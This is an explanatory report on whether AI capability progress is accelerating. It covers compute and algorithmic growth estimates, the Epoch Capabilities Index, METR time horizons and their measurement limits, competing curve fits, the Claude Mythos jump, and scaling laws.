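# Is AI progress accelerating? Scaling, bottlenecks and the long-run history of technological change

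## AI progress, its inputs, and what acceleration means

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved rapidly over the past decade, and researchers disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up and how long it can last. Most of the disagreement concerns language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then answer questions, write software or attempt a proof. Some of the dispute is about facts, such as how fast companies can add computing power, but much of it is about how to measure progress. Researchers have no agreed unit for how capable a model is, and the same series of models can seem to improve steadily, explosively or sluggishly depending on the scale used.

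### What goes into a model

A developer trains a language model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Loss* is the model's average error in predicting text, and it falls fairly regularly as developers use more compute, more data and larger models. *Scaling laws* are the formulas researchers fit to this decline.

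It is hard to tell from a model's loss how well it can do a practical task such as fixing a bug, so people mostly judge models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them. This often happens within a few years or even months.

Adding compute is not the only way to improve a model. In 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, cites an estimate that this change improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. Such gains count as *algorithmic progress*, in which better methods or data reduce the compute that developers need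 to reach a given capability over time.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. If a company trains its new model with 4 times last year's compute, and its methods have become 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 12-fold. With last year's methods, the company would have needed 12 times last year's compute to build an equally good model.

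Those figures are close to real estimates. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give one in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

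### Three arguments about the pace

The argument from exponential scaling starts with those growth rates. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, and capability follows effective compute, then capability should keep rising for as long as companies can keep multiplying the inputs. How fast it rises depends on the relationship between the two. If each further step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, tenfold growth produces one step a year, and progress is steady. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year too. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and anything in between.

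The argument from bottlenecks is that progress needs many things to improve together, including chips, data, electricity, experiments and the separate skills a useful worker needs. One slow input can then limit overall progress, however fast the others grow. The Epoch AI essay describes a possible case in which the best new methods help mainly in very large training runs. A company that multiplies its research effort without also enlarging its training runs may then gain little.

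The argument from history is based on economic growth over thousands of years. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. Growth sped up markedly around the farming and industrial revolutions. If this reflects a lasting pattern, another speed-up may be coming, and Roodman considers AI its most plausible cause.

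### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

All three arguments depend on words for growth that people use loosely. A quantity grows *linearly* if it adds the same amount each year (10, 12, 14, 16) and *exponentially* if it multiplies by the same factor each year (10, 20, 40, 80). Exponential growth bends upward on an ordinary chart but makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The yearly gains keep getting bigger while the percentage growth rate stays constant, so two people can look at the same data and reasonably disagree about whether it is "accelerating". Acceleration only has a definite meaning as a rise in the rate of progress *on a stated scale*.

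Growth is *superexponential* if the percentage rate itself rises. *Hyperbolic* growth is the extreme case, in which the rate rises with the size of the growing thing and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The equation that Roodman uses, with slightly changed letters, is

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here y is the size of the quantity, t is time, a sets the basic pace, and b measures how strongly growth feeds on size. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of a·y^b. If b is zero, the rate is always a, which is ordinary exponential growth. If b is positive, a bigger y grows at a faster percentage rate, becomes bigger still, and so on. Starting from a size y0, the solution is

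y(t) = (y0^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks at a constant speed. When it hits zero, y is infinite, and this happens at time

T = 1/(a·b·y0^b)

With y0 = 1, a = 0.02 and b = 1, growth starts at 2% a year and T is 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, with infinitely many doublings before year 50. An exponential that starts at the same 2% doubles about every 35 years and has not even tripled by year 50. After ten years, though, the two curves are still close, at 1.25 and 1.22, and noisy data could easily hide the difference.

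Superexponential growth can keep speeding up and still be finite on every date. Roodman mentions double exponentials, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, as an example. Other superexponential formulas reach infinity on a specific "blow-up" date, but no physical quantity can become infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems frictions typically slow growth long before that date and produce an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows where the bend would come for AI that improves AI research. A blow-up date is best read as the date by which the formula must have stopped working.

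### How the two main yardsticks work

Applying any of this to AI requires a measure of progress to use as y. The two most debated measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon.

The ECI is a single score per model, which Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The difficulty it has to get round is that old and new models rarely sit the same exams: a test that stretches a current model would give a model from 2019 zero, and an exam fit for the 2019 model would give the current one full marks. Epoch AI borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which was built for students who took different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

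expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4 on the ECI scale) but different slopes. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

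A computer fits every C, D and α at once. If one model took both an old exam and a new one, its results put both exams, and all the other models that took either, on the same scale. The fit includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume any trend over time. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the index, gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65.

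A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, almost all in software and machine learning, that range from one second to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run 30 times faster takes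 8 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock (for 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time), and each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task and β is the steepness of that model's curve. The horizon h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It came to 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

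This is nearly the same equation as the ECI's. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers a task's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures how long people take to do it. That makes the horizon easier to picture, but also easy to overinterpret. Horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter at an 80% success rate, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can be trusted with two-hour jobs. The measured time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

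### One series of models, three verdicts

Ho and colleagues compared the two measures and found that one is roughly the exponential of the other. With C on their original scale, and with a reasonably tight fit (R² of 0.85),

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

A steady rise in C therefore means an exponential rise in the horizon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb for the current scale, which is that 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. The frontier has recently gained about 15 points a year, which implies that its horizon doubles about three times a year, or every four months.

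The table shows an invented series of models that behaves this way. The last column gives the scores these models would get on a benchmark with the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI reports for ARC-AGI.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | 25% |
| 1 | 155 | 8 hours | 88% |
| 2 | 170 | 64 hours | 99% |
| 3 | 185 | 512 hours | 100% |

The ECI, horizon and benchmark columns describe the same models but suggest different trends. The ECI column rises steadily by 15 points every year. The horizon column gains 7 hours, then 56, then 448, which looks like a take-off. The benchmark column gains 63 points, then 11, then almost none, which looks as if progress has stalled.

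### The missing unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of the columns is right, because nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Existing measures can be used to rank models but not to tell how far apart they are, and claims about speed or acceleration depend on those distances.

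The difference between two scores on a single benchmark doesn't measure the difference in ability. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard problems. The same gain of 20 percentage points could come from a real advance in mathematical ability or from one newly learned trick that solves 60 similar problems.

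The ECI pools many benchmarks, and Epoch AI claims that its scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis replies that this equality comes from the formula. Under the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on any benchmark counts as half as large a gain as going from 50% to 88%, after adjusting for slope. Other S-shaped curves would fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis grants that swapping one common curve for another would change the chart's fine detail far more than its overall shape, so this objection on its own is modest.

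Time horizons have a real unit, and Vaintrob counts them among the more natural measures for that reason. Lewis thinks some of the exponential growth in METR's chart comes from how people and tasks are related, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's skill. By his figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one release would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Taking the logarithm of the horizon undoes this exponential and produces a straight line like the ECI's.

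This seems right if the question is how intelligent a model is. It is less convincing for an employer who wants to know how long a job a model can take on, because the employer cares about the hours themselves.

Lewis's more damaging point is about the 2024 upturn. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability on their scale rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and they noted that METR's horizons appear to have sped up at about the same time. Lewis suspects that these two measures share a defect, even though they use different data and seem to confirm each other. Around 2024, benchmark makers released many tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, all areas where reasoning models are strong. He estimates that these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones.

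METR's tasks have a similar division between short and long. The short ones are single steps that take under a minute, and the long ones resemble chains of steps that must all succeed. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by only five points on a one-step task, but from 35% to 60% on a ten-step task. A constant rate of improvement per step would therefore look like a sudden acceleration once models reached the long tasks. They were roughly at that point in 2024.

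Lewis himself calls this explanation of the upturn far from conclusive. The ECI fits a separate slope to each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks should not bend its trend line unless the assumed curve is wrong or the mix of skills has shifted. METR's formula has one slope per model and none per task, so the concern applies more strongly there. When Kwa and colleagues left out the single-step tasks, the horizon grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than their full-suite trend since 2019, which is equally consistent with a real speed-up and an artefact. The agreement between the two indices is therefore probably weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. Vaintrob similarly guesses that twenty benchmarks with one trend might amount to something like three data points.

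### Ways round the problem

According to Epoch AI, the slope of the ECI means nothing in absolute terms, but a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. If progress went from 8 points a year to 16, it doubled, whatever a point is worth, provided a point is worth the same at both ends of the scale. But frontier models after any date always score higher than those before it, so a change in slope could reflect either a change in the rate of progress or a difference in what a point is worth higher on the scale. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

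Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data with no acceleration, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

Another option is to drop the scores and measure the time between fixed milestones. Vaintrob favours tracking milestones of this sort. Recording when a model could first do something doesn't require a capability scale. But shrinking gaps between milestones don't by themselves show that progress is accelerating, because the gaps depend on which milestones are chosen. Suppose again that the horizon doubles every four months. With milestones at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, each gap is four months. With milestones at 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, the gaps are 4, 2.3 and 1.7 months, and progress appears to be speeding up. Choosing the milestones therefore implicitly chooses a scale.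 Milestones fixed in advance are still good for testing forecasts, because a forecaster who expected a given feat in 2030 and got it in 2026 was wrong on any scale.

Economic measures also avoid some of these problems. Lewis considers them the least bad, since what customers pay for a better model is at least a real quantity that people care about. It measures how much the improvement is worth to them, and a small improvement can be worth a great deal if it makes a model reliable enough for a business to use.

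The inputs don't have this problem. Operations, dollars and researchers all have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say "four times as much compute". Estimates of algorithmic progress do have the problem in practice. The definition only requires knowing when two models are *equally* capable, and an ordering is enough for that, but researchers seldom have two equally capable models, trained years apart, whose compute they know. They therefore interpolate along a capability scale. Ho and colleagues did this using three generations of Meta's Llama models as their guide to how capability rises with compute. Llama 2 implied an efficiency gain of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implied 20 times. Across the studies that the Epoch AI essay collects, the error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

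The efficiency gain from a better method may depend on the amount of training compute. The essay cites experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 operations of training compute, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient, and at 3×10^16 it was 26 times. If that pattern holds at larger scales, part of the gain that researchers attribute to better methods comes from bigger training runs, and a claim that efficiency has tripled needs to specify the compute level.

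## Whether published measurements show a speed-up

Published measurements show that AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, at least in programming and mathematics. It is harder to tell whether the pace rose once and then held or is still rising, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress on four metrics. The first two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows models five attempts to submit working code, without external tools.

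Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a straight line, which means a gain of the same number of points every year. The second used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and the third used an algorithm to determine whether the line should bend. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The time horizon was on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line for that metric means ordinary exponential growth in hours.

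A flexible curve can nearly always match past data, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the models released up to some date, measured the error in its predictions over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. The first cut-off for the ECI was June 2024. Epoch AI's main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only record-setting models, or filling in a value for every day so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

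On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This may be because developers have not aimed their recent training at its unusual conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

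The winning fit reflects some hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well when it chose to split the models into two groups. Withholding later scores when fitting the curve doesn't remove that hindsight. The fit also can't separate the effects of two changes that developers made within the same few months. They began using more computation on each answer, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

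### Why the shape of the curve stays open

To test the ranking, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time (or a tenth of the series for daily data) and kept every curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. Several steepening curves also did well on each of the three metrics, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a series of models has gained 14 points a year for two years. A hyperbola can follow almost the same path:

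score = 2730/(13 − t) − 50

where t is the number of years from now.

| Years from now | Straight line | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 132 | 132 |
| −1 | 146 | 145 |
| 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 168.4 |
| 3 | 202 | 223 |
| 5 | 230 | 291 |

The two curves differ by at most about a point in the past and by 1.4 points six months ahead. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent frontier models extend about 3 points either side of the estimate, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart with a six-month test. The gap grows to 61 points after five years, and the hyperbola goes to infinity in year 13. Using the rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a 61-point gap is about 12 doublings, or a factor of more than 4,000.

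A good six-month forecasting record therefore justifies guesses about the next few models, but not about whether growth over a decade will be steady or explosive. A forecaster who picks the hyperbola because it "fits the data" has mostly assumed explosive growth by choosing that curve.

### Where the break falls

Epoch AI reports that Ho and colleagues found a 90% speed-up in progress on the ECI, beginning in April 2024. The recent pace is about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before the speed-up. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

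A later comparison by Epoch AI sorts models by type instead of date. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The 6 does not contradict the earlier figure of 8 points a year, because the 8 covers the whole frontier before April 2024, while the 6 covers only models without reasoning training, including several released after that date.

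The April break came five months before OpenAI's first reasoning models, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning training explains the whole speed-up. Non-reasoning models also sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4 Turbo, had reached only 127.6. GPT-4.5 then scored 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of ten points in under eleven months. The average of 6 points a year combines about a year of very little progress with a later period of progress at almost twice that rate.

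The standstill may be partly due to uncertainty in GPT-4's score. Its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, and if the true score was towards the lower end, progress in the following year was faster than it looks. But the order of events suggests that something besides reasoning training helped, and we can't tell from the published scores what it was.

The ECI shows no further acceleration after the break, up to mid-2026. Its frontier rose 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year.

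The faster pace lasted for almost two years, so reasoning training did not simply produce a one-off jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace. The most common deflationary reading, that reasoning training produced a single step, fits the ECI rather well if "step" means a one-off change in the *rate* of progress. In that sense, progress accelerated in 2024 but was not still accelerating in mid-2026. The new rate may not last, since it may depend on how much more developers can get out of one family of training methods.

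### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be closer to three to five months, though this estimate was based on only a handful of models. In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones. This version, Time Horizon 1.1, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A correction in March then cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at the faster pace.

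These figures depend heavily on when the period starts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded horizons for five well-known models, which imply the following doubling times between them.

| Period | Change in horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (March 2022 to March 2023) | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 4 months |
| GPT-4 to o1 (to December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 6 months |
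| o1 to GPT-5 (to August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (to February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 3 months |

The last three rows show a clear acceleration. The first row does not fit that pattern, because growth between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was nearly as fast as growth after o1. A trend that starts with GPT-4 begins just before a slow stretch, which makes the later growth look like a bigger change. The ECI scores for 2023 show the same slow stretch.

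The last row is also much less certain than it looks. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months, which is slower than the trend since 2019. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was under six weeks, which would be the fastest pace on record.

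The noise comes from the test's design, because METR can locate a model's horizon only by using both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

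The series also has gaps. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may take some time to measure a model after release and may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. Because the frontier changes every month or two, one missing or late model can shift the apparent trend.

### Work that a computer can check

The three metrics that sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics. Software can often check answers in these fields automatically, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

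In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time-horizon benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents to coordinate or compete with, few tasks seriously limit resources, and few penalize mistakes.

That may be right about jobs, but it matters less for the question of pace. If messy, real work always cut a model's horizon to a tenth of its benchmark value, every point on the chart would move down but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection affects the speed of progress only if the gap between tidy and messy work is changing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company task data to argue that the gap is widening.

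In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar, since unreliability has been the main weakness of this technology, and that the chart covers only software tasks. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, so the available evidence suggests that his first objection is about how capable the models are, not how quickly they improve. His second is harder to answer because it requires measurements from other kinds of work.

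In November 2026, METR tried to measure progress in the capabilities that bear on AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

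According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This improvement is compatible with the headline about useless designs if a design can pass a quality threshold without being something a researcher would choose to run.

Two verbal grades a year apart don't give a doubling time for that improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Company records offer some evidence of gains on real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These results don't establish whether progress outside code and mathematics accelerated or stayed steady, because nobody has a comparable series from before 2024.

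### Base ability times reasoning ability

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses METR's data to argue that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. The paper fits several curves to the data for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

The first is a single S-curve in hours, which is steepest in June 2025 and flattens after that. This kind of S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point. The measured horizons around that date lay between o3's 110 minutes and GPT-5's 3 hours, so the ceiling should be between 4 and 6 hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026, four days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. The curve is consistent with only the very bottom of METR's interval for that model.

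Their more interesting proposal splits ability into two parts. In slightly simplified notation,

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon and d is the model's release date. The base ability b covers model size, data and all training except reasoning training. The reasoning ability r is zero for models that don't reason. Both b and r follow their own S-curves from 0 to 1, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning is useless without a good base model and greatly increases what a good one can do.

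Multiplying staggered S-curves can produce something that looks exponential for a long time. While every curve is in its early phase, the product grows exponentially. As the first curve levels off, the next is still climbing and keeps the product rising, though at a falling percentage rate. Ge and colleagues prove this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves, and also that the product goes flat once the last curve has passed its steepest point. On this view, a steady exponential trend is a series of separate breakthroughs and lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving.

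In the fitted model, base ability rose fastest in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning ability rises fastest in June 2026. The model's forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off while METR's curve keeps climbing.

The equation also limits how much the horizon can still grow. In June 2026 reasoning ability is at half its maximum, so the bracketed term can at most double. Base ability is already past its halfway point, so it can grow by less than a factor of two. Under the equation, the horizon can therefore never reach four times its June 2026 value. If horizons double every four months, they will reach that limit around February 2027, so the prediction will soon be easy to test.

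In November 2026, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against the plateau, but it is not yet decisive. At a four-month doubling time, five months of growth multiplies the horizon by about 2.4, which is still under the limit. A slowdown that began in July would also be hard to detect because the uncertainty about one model can span more than three doublings.

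The paper's statistics don't add much support. The two-part model has a lower average squared error than METR's exponential (204 against 340), but it has more adjustable parameters, and Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting. They also measured them in raw horizon length, so a few AI models with the longest horizons dominate the average. METR fits the logarithm instead, which gives a doubling in 2020 the same weight as one in 2025. The single S-curve, which was the first of the fits to fail, had the lowest error, at 27.

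Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and offer their model as an alternative to METR's trend, not a refutation of it. The data alone cannot rule out either curve. Their underlying point holds even though the first one fails. If reasoning training is a one-time gain, extrapolating the trend in a straight line means assuming that developers will find another gain as large, and the trend's history can't show that they will.

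### The Claude Mythos jump

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Opus 4.6. Mythos scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which the company calculates partly from internal benchmarks. Anthropic's models had previously taken half a year to gain that much. Many people took this as the start of a faster trend.

The size of the acceleration depends almost entirely on where one puts the break. Anthropic calculates that a break at Opus 4.5 raises the slope from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, while a break at Opus 4.6 raises it from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure is the slope between two models released two months apart.

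Other measures showed weaker signs of a speed-up. An outside conversion of Anthropic's figures put Mythos at roughly 161 on Epoch AI's public scale, which may be slightly high. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's list reaches about 159.5 at the time Mythos appeared, so Mythos was within the usual margin of error of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 about two weeks later.

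In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that the two indices disagree because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks (long jobs that a model carries out on its own). He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because those skills matter most for automating AI research. He used it to project a time horizon for Mythos of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%.

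The first projection could not be tested because METR's longest task took 30 hours. METR's chart put Mythos at 16 hours, near the top of what the suite could measure. At an 80% success rate, the chart that Naam reproduces shows about 4 hours, which is below Todd's projection but well above the 1 hour that Todd gives for Opus 4.6. Two doublings in two months is far faster than the trend, so there was probably a real jump on long coding tasks.

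Todd considers four explanations for the jump. First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals after lagging on the ECI. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring future gains forward at a rate it couldn't sustain. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. Third, models might be acquiring general planning and error-correction skills that make longer and longer tasks easy. Fourth, AI tools might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd finds the first two explanations most plausible.

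The evidence for a larger training run is indirect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, which is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would have predicted for a leading model by then. If he is right, the run may have been unusually large for Anthropic but not for the industry, which would make it part of Anthropic's catching up. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but did not publish the details. Todd estimates that AI assistance had made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain six months of progress in two months.

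The idea about general planning skills would matter most for forecasts, because it implies that horizons will grow faster and faster. A commenter on Todd's post replies that people don't work this way. A junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a large project for several years, so longer tasks seem to need new skills.

Later releases are better evidence than any of these arguments. Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend in Anthropic's own index. Claude Fable 5 followed in June and scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's scale, about 1.5 points above the estimate for Mythos. At the old pace, the gain over the two months between Mythos and Fable 5 would have been 2.4 points. If Mythos had begun a faster trend, the gain would have been about 5 points at 28.8 points a year, or nearly 12 at 67.4 points a year.

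The public record up to mid-2026 therefore favours a one-time early gain over a new, faster trend. Zvi believes that progress is now accelerating sharply, but he grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a one-time step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. His case rests on models that Anthropic had not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took these models into account, but Anthropic largely redacted their details.

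## Scaling laws: exponential inputs and diminishing returns

AI companies multiply their inputs every year, and scaling laws estimate how much improvement each multiplication brings. These formulas imply poor returns, since even a modest fall in loss takes many times more compute. Progress has still looked fast, which suggests that small changes in loss can matter a great deal.

### From a power law to a floor

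In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss followed a power law in training compute:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Under a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion, however big the model already is. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%.

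To halve the loss, a developer must multiply compute by x, where x^0.05 = 2, so x is 2^20, or about a million. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI trend in which the compute for leading models grows by a factor of 4.5 each year. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about nine years. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

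| Yearly growth | What it represents | Yearly fall in loss | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | Cheaper computation, with flat spending | 1.5% | 46 |
| 3.5 times | Redwood Research's forecast for training compute | 6.1% | 11 |
| 4.5 times | The past trend in training compute | 7.2% | 9 |
| 10 times | Genewein and colleagues' estimate for effective compute | 10.9% | 6 |

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the single power law with a formula in three parts:

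L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and predicts. A and B are constants. E, estimated at 1.69, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove.

Hoffmann's team also found that, as compute increases, model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. This corrected the earlier advice from Kaplan's team to put most of any increase into bigger models. Hoffmann's model, Chinchilla, did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher with about the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text.

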